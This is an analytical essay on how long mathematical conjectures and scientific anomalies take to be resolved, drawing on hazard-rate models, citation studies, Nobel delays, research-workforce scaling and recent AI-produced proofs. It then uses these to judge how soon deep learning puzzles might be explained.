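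In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), Hisano and Sornette responded to an estimate in *New Scientist* that mathematicians had about a 50% chance of settling "P versus NP" by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The estimate was based on only 18 solved problems, whereas Hisano and Sornette used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open.

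They found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population, which they took as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. This growth distorts any list of solved problems. A conjecture can have a lag of 100 years only if somebody posed it at least 100 years ago, when there were far fewer mathematicians to pose any. If *f*(τ) is the true distribution of lags and *a* is the growth rate, the observed distribution is

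$$f_{\text{observed}}(\tau) \propto f(\tau)\,e^{-a\tau}$$

When *a* is 0.02, a lag of 100 years appears only about 14% (e<sup>−2</sup>) as often as it would if the supply of conjectures had been steady. Very different true distributions can therefore look much the same. Hisano and Sornette tried four mathematical forms and could not tell which fitted best. They also concluded that the list was missing many conjectures that mathematicians had settled within a few decades. They chose the simplest form, a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, because the data could not rule it out.

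The Kaplan–Meier method partly avoids this objection because it compares each conjecture only with others that reached the same age. But it still assumes that a conjecture of a given age was as likely to be solved in 1850 as in 2000. If there are now more mathematicians per problem, or they have better tools, one curve cannot describe both periods. The method also cannot correct for conjectures missing from the data.

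The two estimates are also further apart than they look, because Hisano and Sornette's 100 years is an average wait and Bergal's 117 years is a half-life. If the chance of resolution is the same every year, a half-life of 117 years means an average wait of 169 years.

From their rate of 1% a year, Hisano and Sornette estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. This equals the chance of a solution within 53 years of 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012, however, it had already gone unsolved for 41 years. At the same rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11%. The problem was still unsolved in 2024, which is consistent with either figure.

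### Laplace's rule and the theorems of 2026

Other forecasters use only an anomaly's age. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, the chance that mathematicians settle an *n*-year-old conjecture within the next *t* years is

$$\frac{t}{n+t+1}$$

Under Laplace's rule, a 50-year-old conjecture has a 16% chance of being solved in the next ten years, and a 200-year-old one has a 5% chance. The rule also gives a conjecture an even chance of being solved within about as many years as it has already been open. If conjectures are instead solved at a constant rate, age makes no difference, and the chance over ten years is about 6% using Bergal's half-life and 10% using Hisano and Sornette's rate.

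The choice of a year as the unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI, a research institute, illustrates this with a country that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If the decade is treated as a single trial, the rule gives a 67% chance of no earthquakes in the next decade. If it is treated as ten yearly trials, the chance is 52%. The choice of unit matters less when the record is long relative to the unit. For a 20-year-old conjecture, the chance of a solution in the next year is 4.5% with yearly trials and 4.7% with monthly ones.

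*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2022) lists 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia with the approximate years in which they were posed. The rule implied, with 90% confidence, that mathematicians would solve 6 to 16 of them within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. This is a better test than fitting a curve to past data, because nobody can choose the list to suit the result. The first check was due in November 2025, but Sempere does not seem to have published a count.

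In 2026 AI systems began to solve open problems much faster than these models predict. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI announced 372 results that settle open problems or make substantial progress on them, almost all produced by one AI agent from one prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The conjecture was 167 years old, so Bergal's half-life and Laplace's rule would both have given it about a 0.6% chance of being solved in any particular year.

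Six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were open at the start of 2026, and AI settled two of them that year, counting the Navier–Stokes proof that uses an outside force. If each open problem had an independent 1% chance of being settled in a given year, two or more would be settled in the same year only about once in 700 years.

That figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence because it singles out the most striking successes after the fact. The 372 results have a similar weakness, since calculating a hazard rate also requires the number of problems that AI systems left unsolved. The systems' successes were also uneven. As late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that the greatest ones had come from problems posed by a single mathematician, Paul Erdős. Still, a constant or falling hazard rate describes mathematics in 2026 poorly,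 and the half-lives are best applied to earlier years.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to anomalies. Bergal suggests using the half-life for open theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones. A mathematician starts with an exact statement of the problem and needs no new measurements, whereas physicists studying superconductivity lacked a basic fact about it for 22 years. A proof may also explain very little. The singularity proofs, for example, did little to explain the statistics of turbulence.

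### How long good papers go unnoticed

The largest datasets on delay in science come from citations. van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, gave the name "Sleeping Beauty" to a paper that hardly anyone cites for years and many people then cite suddenly. He searched about 20 million articles published since 1980. Of roughly a million from 1988, only 48 received at most one citation a year for ten years and then more than 20 in the next four. His fitted formula for the number of such papers is

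$$N \propto s^{-2.7}\,c_s^{\,2.5}\,c_w^{-6.6}$$

where *s* is the length of the sleep, *c*<sub>s</sub> the citations during it and *c*<sub>w</sub> the citations on waking. Other things being equal, a sleep twice as long is about 6.5 times rarer, and an awakening twice as strong is nearly 100 times rarer.

Counts of papers with delayed recognition depend on arbitrary thresholds. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* cites an estimate by Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield that 1.3 per 10,000 papers have delayed recognition. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, van Raan and Winnink (2019) estimated that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of later being cited often.

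Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, did away with the thresholds. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year, *c*<sub>0</sub>, to those in its best year, *t*<sub>m</sub>, and add up how far the actual citations *c*<sub>t</sub> fall below the line:

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1,\,c_t)}, \qquad \ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t$$

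Suppose a paper has no citations until its tenth year, when it receives 20. The line rises by two a year, and *B* is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18, or 90. If the 20 citations come in the twentieth year instead, *B* is 190.

Ke and colleagues found that 22 million papers formed a continuous range, with no natural gap between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers. A 1906 paper on adsorption (how dissolved substances stick to surfaces) had the highest score, 11,600, and awoke in 2002. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, had suggested that awakenings might happen by chance. Ke and colleagues' data are evidence against this for the extreme cases. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping each paper's total, the highest score was only 30, while real physics papers reached more than 1,700.

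These delays run from a result's publication to the point when others begin to cite it heavily, so they don't measure how long an anomaly took to explain. Often nobody was puzzled in between. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data drew little attention until 2002, but statisticians were not puzzling over how to do this in the meantime. The second paper on the list is a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide. Alessandro Flammini, one of the team, explains in *Like Sleeping Beauty, some research lies dormant for decades, study finds* (2015) that it became important because the compound is used to make graphene, an application that nobody had foreseen. About 80% of the top thousand papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so many of them apparently became heavily cited only after someone found a new use for them.

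Delayed recognition can still be part of a lag, as it was when few physicists took up Gribov and Pontecorvo's idea about solar neutrinos. But a citation study would measure the delay from their proposal and miss any time scientists spent without the right idea.

### How long Nobel Prizes take

In *The Nobel Prize delay*, Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) measured the time between a discovery's publication and its Nobel Prize. They took the publication dates mainly from the Nobel Foundation's website and, where these were unclear, used the date of the laureate's paper they judged most relevant. Before 1940, 11% of physics prizes, 15% of chemistry prizes and 24% of medicine prizes came more than 20 years after the discovery. After 1985, the shares were 60%, 52% and 49%. The fitted delay grew by 1.2% a year in physics, which doubles it in about 58 years, and by 0.8% a year in chemistry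 and medicine.

Later figures also show long waits. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, from 2023, gives average waits over the previous decade of 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* gives an average wait from the earliest honoured work of only about 20 years over the whole history of the prizes. *Science is getting harder* finds that before the 1970s about 90% of the papers behind each award were less than 20 years old.

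Becattini and colleagues suspect that committees reach further into the past because groundbreaking discoveries have become rarer. The astrophysicist Martin Rees told National Geographic (2014) that the trend might instead reflect "a growing backlog of potential winners". The team replies that if breakthroughs were more frequent, there should also be more exceptional ones, on the scale of relativity, which they do not see. Their reply depends on judging which recent work is exceptional, which tends to take decades, and the delays alone are not enough to choose between the two explanations.

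The delay before a Nobel Prize measures how long a committee waited to reward a result. Bednorz and Müller received their prize in 1987, a year after a discovery that physicists still cannot fully explain. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer waited 15 years for theirs.

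## Whether more researchers, human or AI, shorten the wait

The old base rates stopped applying to mathematics in 2026 because AI systems began to do much of the work. Researchers might also explain deep learning sooner than they explained earlier anomalies if far more people or AI systems work on it. How much sooner depends on how much adding researchers speeds up the work.

### A model of the workforce

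Suppose the hazard rate *h*, the yearly chance that an open anomaly gets its explanation, is proportional to a power of the number of researchers *N*:

$$h = h_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the rate with the present workforce, *N*<sub>0</sub>, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers explain anomalies ten times as fast, and if λ is 0.5, about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. The table shows how a tenfold workforce would change a half-life of 44 years, the figure for the hand-picked cases still open after a year.

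| λ | Rate multiplied by | New half-life | Chance of an explanation within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 44 years | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 14 years | 40% |
| 1 | 10 | 4.4 years | 80% |

In this model, every doubling of the number of research groups has the same effect, so going from one group to two helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. In practice, later doublings probably help less. Only one group produced data on solar neutrinos for two decades, and a second detector then changed the argument considerably. By contrast, some 100,000 papers have left the cuprates unexplained. λ may well fall as a field grows, so treating it as fixed is a simplification.

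The model also assumes that extra researchers can shorten the whole wait. If part of it is fixed, the expected lag is

$$T = T_{\text{fixed}} + T_0\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where *T*<sub>0</sub> is the length of the other part with the present workforce. Superconductivity took 46 years to explain, and physicists needed quantum mechanics, which was not usable for the first 16. If λ was 0.5, ten times as many people working on superconductivity would have cut the other 30 years to 9.5, for a total of about 25. A thousand times as many would still have taken 17 years. Even these figures are optimistic, because physicists spent some of the 30 years without the separated isotopes that gave them their best clue. On the other hand, the wait for quantum mechanics was fixed only for people working on superconductivity. More physicists studying atoms might have produced it earlier, so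 a general increase in the number of researchers could shorten such waits too.

### Duplication, crowding and waiting

The simplest reason for a low λ is that researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose an anomaly has ten plausible approaches, only one of them is right, and one researcher is enough to try each. If everyone picks an approach at random, the chance that at least one of ten researchers picks the right one is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. With a hundred researchers it is almost 100%, so ten times as many people raise the chance by a factor of only about 1.5.

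In reality, researchers tend to crowd onto the popular approach. Most astronomers who studied gamma-ray bursts before 1991 favoured neutron stars in the Milky Way as the source, and most theorists of the simplex method analysed the textbook version. Suppose nine in ten researchers choose the popular approach, the rest spread out evenly over the others, and the right approach is one of the unpopular ones. Then the chance that at least one researcher tries it is 11% with ten researchers and 67% with a hundred. A hundred researchers who crowd together do about as well as ten who choose at random. If crowding gets worse as a field grows, it also lowers λ.

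Some steps have to wait for an instrument, a material or an idea from elsewhere. More theorists would only have added more explanations for gamma-ray bursts, because nobody could choose between them until a satellite located a burst precisely.

### Whether research has become less productive

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity, and measured both for industries, products and firms. In nearly every case, the number of researchers had risen substantially while their productivity had fallen sharply. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

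Harder problems may explain only part of this decline. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers achieve only √18, or about 4.2, times as much on equally hard problems. Duplication and crowding would then account for a factor of 4.2 in the decline, and harder problems for another 4.2. The chip figures alone aren't enough to determine λ, because the problems changed while the workforce grew.

The finding is about output, so it bears only indirectly on how long anomalies take to explain. Each doubling of chip density brings new engineering problems, whereas an anomaly stays the same while people work on it. Still, the finding makes it more plausible that researchers solve the easier problems first and that those still open need more work.

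### Whether large fields are slower to accept new ideas

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) bears more directly on lags, because an explanation has to win over most of a field. Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, overloaded readers judge each one by its relation to well-known work. They also argue that new ideas compete for attention, so none spreads far enough to become established.

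The citation patterns fit this account. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000, so the same papers tend to stay on top in larger fields. As electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the top 0.1% of papers rose from 1.5% to 5.7%.

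Chu and Evans also used a "disruption index", which compares how later researchers cite a paper with how they cite the work it built on:

$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

*N*<sub>F</sub> is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*<sub>B</sub> the number that cite both, and *N*<sub>R</sub> the number that cite only the references. A positive score means that more later papers cite the paper without its references than with them. The predicted share of papers with a positive score falls from 49% in a field of 1,000 papers a year to 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

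But the total number of such papers rises from 490 in the smaller field to 13,000 (13% of 100,000) in the larger one, about a 27-fold increase. If we use papers as a proxy for researchers, a hundredfold increase in researchers produces this 27-fold increase, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. The share of papers in the top 5% for disruption falls from 8.8% to 0.6%, so their number rises from 88 to 600, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. Both estimates are very rough. Chu and Evans could reply that a new idea does little good if the field overlooks it.

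Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. For example, fields age as they grow, although field size still mattered after Chu and Evans accounted for time. Citations are also an imperfect sign of what researchers believe.

In 2023 Michael Park and colleagues used a version of the same index to argue that science as a whole had become less disruptive. According to *Pandora's Box* (2023), they analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, and found the same trend in four other collections of papers. Even if this finding were well established, we could infer little about λ from it, because it concerns output over time.

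The reported decline in disruptiveness is not secure. When a database entry has no references, *N*<sub>B</sub> and *N*<sub>R</sub> are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) shows that the share of such entries fell over the years, and that most of the original documents had references that the database missed. Without the faulty entries, the decline disappears for papers and shrinks for patents. The same flaw could affect Chu and Evans's disruption figures, though not their citation rankings.

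### Small teams and large ones

A separate question is how to organize a workforce of a given size. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017, published in *Nature* in 2019), Wu, Wang and Evans compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Papers ranked 70% lower for disruption as teams grew from one member to fifty. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for each paper's subject.

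Important papers can have low scores. One of the team's examples is a paper that reported making a new state of matter, a Bose–Einstein condensate, from sodium atoms. It helped Wolfgang Ketterle win a Nobel Prize, but later papers nearly always cite it together with earlier work, so it counts as developing existing ideas.

The result is now in doubt. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams list more references, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of them, which automatically lowers the disruption score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar lists, disruption rose with team size. They also scored each paper against one reference at a time and averaged the results. This version better identified prize-winning work and other recognized breakthroughs, and it also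 gave larger teams higher scores.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had reported that the small-team advantage remains after adjusting for the number of references, and that counting citations for only five years can hide it. But Huang and Xie's deletion test reversed the pattern whether they counted citations for two years, thirty years or without limit. They acknowledge that deleting references has side effects, but the check against recognized breakthroughs makes their evidence stronger than Lin, Li and Wu's.

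The historical cases suggest that explaining anomalies takes both small and large teams. Gold and Laughlin each published alone, and three people produced BCS theory. Large collaborations made the measurements that settled the solar neutrino problem.

### AI agents as a workforce

AI systems could add researchers much faster than universities can, because running another copy of a model requires only computing power. They may also think faster than people, which would shorten even the steps that must be done in sequence, as long as those steps consist of thinking. Much of the best evidence so far comes from AI work on mathematical proofs.

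In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude translated a simplified version of his argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with occasional instructions from one researcher. They took 11 days, and mathematicians had expected the work to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to do the same work, said the result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalization can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

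The following month Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published arguments, and they also proved a new result in group theory.

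AI agents have some of the same trouble working together as people do. Several early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of which statements still needed proofs.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second attempt, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. λ should not be calculated from this speedup, because the teams differed in more than size. The first team wrote about 6 billion tokens in 264 hours, or 23 million an hour. The second wrote a third as many, at about 70 million an hour. So a team at least ten times as large wrote only three times as fast, and the other factor of three came from writing less. The second team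 had a newer model and 47 lemmas (intermediate results) from the first proof, which probably explains part of that reduction. It also had no researcher directing it.

A group led from Tsinghua University measured the benefit of parallel work more directly while translating parts of the classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that running independent tasks side by side made the work 4.2 times faster. The group's proof contains 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain in which each statement depends on the one before has 458. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depends on, unlimited agents could make the work at most 30,298/458, or about 66, times faster.

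Agents translating a known proof can partly avoid this limit because they know in advance what the intermediate results will be. One agent can assume a result while another is still proving it. Researchers working on an unexplained anomaly don't know the intermediate results in advance.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a better guide to original work. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026), the question had been open since 2008. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

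The system built on ideas that mathematicians had already published, much as Gold drew on earlier work about neutron stars. Human specialists were also making progress, and a group at Stanford had settled a special case in August. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, thinks humans would very likely have proved it given some more years.

### From proofs to explanations

AI agents can search for proofs quickly because they have an exact statement to prove and an easy way to check each attempt, so they can try thousands of wrong ideas without taking up other people's time. An explanation of an anomaly has to predict the phenomenon, pass tests and be accepted by most of the field, and no computer program can check all of that.

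Deep learning is better suited to automation than most sciences in one respect, because many of its experiments are computer programs. An AI agent with an idea about the random-label puzzle could train small networks to test it the same day. But experiments on the largest models need the same kind of chips the agents run on.

Tests also show only whether predictions are right. If developers reward AI systems for accurate predictions about neural networks, they might get something like AlphaFold, which predicts very well but does not give researchers the explanation they wanted. Developers could ask for short, general accounts instead, but somebody would still have to judge whether these explain anything.

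Agreeing on explanations could become the slowest step. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he does not yet understand the proof but believes it because Lean has checked it and human experts have gone through it. Given the number of new AI results, he wonders "when if ever we'll have time to digest it all". Mathematicians can accept a checked theorem before they understand it, as they did with the Navier–Stokes proof. It makes little sense to accept an explanation that way, since its purpose is to help people understand the phenomenon. If AI systems produce candidate explanations faster than researchers can assess them, the field may fall back on familiar ideas, as Chu and Evans found in crowded fields.

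Agreeing on an explanation need not take decades. Physicists accepted Laughlin's theory within a few years. When Aaronson announced the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, four specialists had already written a clearer exposition of it. AI systems could also help people agree by designing experiments for which rival explanations predict different results.

AI systems have begun to solve problems outside pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions two open problems in the physics of black holes. Solving a theoretical problem in physics is closer to explaining nature than translating a known proof is, but it does not by itself show that an account fits new observations. A more direct test for deep learning would be whether an AI system's account of the random-label puzzle correctly predicts the results of new experiments and persuades the specialists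 who now disagree about the puzzle.

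## Which historical cases deep learning resembles

The benefit of adding researchers depends on whether deep learning is more like pulsars, which astronomers explained quickly with existing ideas, or like turbulence, which is still only partly explained. Deep learning seems to have puzzles of both kinds.

### Five puzzles and their ages

| Puzzle | Noticed | Leading explanation | Standing in late 2026 |
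|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent: error on new data rises and then falls again as networks grow | About 1990, famous from 2019 | A model that can only just fit its data is thrown off by noise | Explained in simple models only |
| Grokking: a network generalizes long after memorizing its data | 2022 | The network is slowly finding the task's structure | Disputed, with good tests on small tasks |
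| Edge of stability: training raises the curvature of the error surface to a fixed limit | 2018–2021 | Oscillations stop the curvature from rising further | Limit largely explained, rise not |
| Scaling-law exponents: how fast error falls with more data or larger networks | 2017–2020 | Statistics of the data, or general features of networks | Disputed |
| Adam beats plain gradient descent on language models | By 2020 | Several, none sufficient alone | Open |

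Wilson traces double descent back about three decades before 2019. Theorists can calculate it exactly for linear regression. Suppose a statistician fits *d* coefficients to *n* examples with random inputs and noise of variance σ², choosing the smallest coefficients if several sets fit perfectly. In the standard case, the noise adds this much to the expected error on new data:

$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{n-d-1}\quad(d<n-1),\qquad \sigma^2\frac{n}{d-n-1}\quad(d>n+1)$$

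With 100 examples, that is about σ² for 50 coefficients, 10σ² for 90, 11σ² for 110 and σ² again for 200. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes similar results for other solvable models. But *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) still calls the effect poorly understood in modern networks.

Grokking has attracted at least five rival explanations. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), Jeong, Kim and Hwang trained a network on 40% of the multiplication table for the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. It memorized those entries within 390 steps but typically needed 64,050 to get the rest right. From the table alone, they calculated a 16-dimensional part of the network's 120-dimensional space where the solution should lie. When they confined the network to that part, the delay fell to 150 steps. This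 is a strong test of their explanation, but the calculation relies on exact symmetries that ordinary text does not have.

The limit in the edge of stability follows from the training rule. Along a direction with curvature *s*, a step of size η changes the distance *x* from the minimum to

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta s)\,x_t$$

If the curvature *s* is more than 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots by more than the last. In one network in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), η was 0.5 and the curvature settled near 4, as the rule implies. By 2022 theorists had shown how overshooting moves the network towards flatter regions. They understand less well why the curvature rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming this rise, and proposes conditions under which it happens.

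Scaling laws are the most like turbulence. A language model's error falls towards a floor roughly as *P*<sup>−α</sup>, where *P* is the amount of training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

where γ measures how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as one reads more of the preceding text, and β how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched small language models trained on two collections of text.

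Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that α is one-third for a wide range of data, and that the data mainly affect the constant in front. This is much like Kolmogorov's −5/3 law, whose constant also comes from experiments. The evidence they cite cannot yet settle the matter, because the exponent for one well-known set of models was 0.28 in the original analysis and 0.37 in a later one. Training similar models on texts with very different statistics would be a better test.

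Adam is a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, compared it to gradient descent with momentum on text, images, DNA and graphs. Adam outperformed gradient descent even on DNA data with only five symbols, all about equally common, which is hard to explain by the popular theory that Adam copes better with rare words. The most consistent pattern was that Adam did better relative to gradient descent as the number of examples per step increased, but no single factor explained all the results.

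It is not surprising that these puzzles are still open. They became widely known between four and about nine years ago, and three-quarters of the hand-picked historical cases were still unexplained after ten years. The table also leaves out puzzles that researchers solved quickly. In 2020, for example, researchers found that late in training, a network's internal representations of each class form a tight cluster, and the clusters for different classes spread out evenly. Simon and colleagues cite a 2021 explanation that holds under particular conditions.

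### The case that a theory is emerging

Simon and colleagues give five kinds of evidence for their "learning mechanics":

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks with no nonlinear steps, for instance, learn the strongest patterns in their data first.
- Networks become simpler to describe as they become infinitely wide, because one can follow the population of units instead of each unit.
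- Some overall quantities obey simple laws, such as the scaling laws.
- Theorists have worked out how some training settings should change with a network's size, so engineers can tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one.
- Different networks often behave alike. Image generators of different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The simple laws and the similarities between networks are good evidence that there is something regular to explain, but weaker evidence that an explanation is close, because they are themselves unexplained. As Simon and colleagues point out, physicists found many laws before they understood them. But the London equation of superconductivity took 22 years to explain, and Kolmogorov's −5/3 law still hasn't been derived from the fluid equations after 85 years.

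They also answer the objection that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that the field is now much larger, and that major sciences have usually taken "at least several decades" to develop. They do not say which sciences they mean or which event they count from. Quantum mechanics took 25 years from Planck's formula of 1900, or 40 from Johann Balmer's 1885 formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits. Thermodynamics took 26 years from Carnot's book, or 138 from Newcomen's engine. Newton published his laws of motion 78 years after Kepler's first two laws of planetary motion appeared.

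"Several decades" is about right if we count from when somebody first put the problem in a workable form. For deep learning, that could be 1958 (68 years ago), when Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network; 1995 (31 years ago), when Breiman asked why large networks do not overfit; or 2012 (14 years ago), when a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The reply works well only if we count from 2012, and Simon and colleagues themselves trace the theory back to the perceptron. It also draws only on sciences that succeeded, which leaves out problems that are still unsolved, such as turbulence.

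Their forecast is more ambitious than the reply. They list ten open questions, including how to predict scaling exponents, what makes a good optimizer and what a theory of natural data would look like. They expect a theory to answer all ten within a decade. If the questions were independent, each would need a 93% chance of being answered in that time to give an even chance of answering them all. That corresponds to a half-life of about 2.6 years, compared with 31 years for the historical cases. The questions are not independent, since a theory of data might answer several at once. AI systems may also speed up the work, and some questions are so broad that people will disagree about whether they have been answered. Still, answering all ten by 2036 would be exceptionally fast.

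### Physics before the Second World War

In April 2026 two researchers argued on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, about which stage of physics deep learning theory has reached. Lawrence Chan, who posts as LawrenceC, had reviewed the case for learning mechanics and found it unconvincing in its stronger forms. Dmitry Vaintrob replied with a thought experiment. Suppose people feared that the Sun would destroy the Earth, but had only the physics of the years before the Second World War. Their tools would explain little about the Sun's interior, but that would not mean they were on the wrong track. Physicists reached the modern theory of particles by improving such tools, and a theory explains only a small fraction of what people observe until it has most of its parts.

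Chan answered that pre-war physicists already knew a great deal about the Sun. By the late 1920s they knew from its spectrum that it consists mostly of hydrogen and helium. They also had a good idea of its energy source. Francis Aston's measurements around 1920 showed that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, and Arthur Eddington argued that the missing mass becomes sunlight. Eddington did not know how the nuclei fuse, but the mass difference alone gives a useful estimate. If the Sun were all hydrogen, it could shine at its present power for

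$$\frac{0.007\times 2.0\times10^{30}\ \text{kg}\times(3.0\times10^{8}\ \text{m/s})^2}{3.8\times10^{26}\ \text{W}} \approx 3.3\times10^{18}\ \text{s}$$

or about 100 billion years. It would last about ten billion if only a tenth of the hydrogen took part.

In Chan's view, deep learning has only a rudimentary counterpart to either piece of knowledge. Scaling laws resemble the statistical relations astronomers had found between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars. But nobody can explain how training produces capable systems the way Eddington could explain what powers the Sun. Chan compared the random-label experiment of 2016 to Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was about 20 million years old, which was far too young to fit the fossil record. More work within classical physics would not have corrected the estimate, because the Sun is powered by nuclear energy, which Kelvin did not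 know about.

Chan was right about the history, as Vaintrob largely conceded. By 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the main fusion reactions. Vaintrob's general point still holds if we move the analogy back to the 1890s, when physicists had useful tools but did not know the Sun's energy source. That version is less encouraging, because physicists had to discover radioactivity, relativity and quantum mechanics before they could explain it. Explaining deep learning is unlikely to require new laws of nature, since people wrote the training rule, but it may require new concepts, as explaining superconductivity did after 1927.

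A few days later, after talking with Vaintrob and others and reading more about infinitely wide networks, Chan took a milder view in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026). Earlier work on these networks divided the combined output of *N* units by √*N*. Each parameter then moves by only about 1/√*N* during training, or a hundredth for 10,000 units, so the network's internal representations barely change. Dividing by *N* instead makes the parameters move by an amount that does not shrink with width, and the network can learn new features, as real networks do.

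Greg Yang and others extended this approach to deep networks and derived the rule for reusing training settings at larger sizes. Chan had thought of this work as one brilliant person's achievement, but now saw it as a line of research in which results built on earlier ones and led to successful predictions. Chan still thought it "far from established" that a theory will explain why large networks generalize and which features they learn. The new work does not address the puzzle that the random-label experiment raised.

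### Four features compared

| Case | Known rules | Full recording | Ready stock of theory | Stable object of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence | Yes | In simulations | Little | Yes |
| Protein folding | Yes | In simulations of small proteins | Some | Yes |
| Superconductivity, 1911–1957 | From about 1927 | No | Mostly from about 1950 | Yes |
| Steam engine, 1712–1850 | No | No | Little | No |
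| Deep learning | For training, not for data | Yes, with access to the model | Some, mainly for simple models | No |

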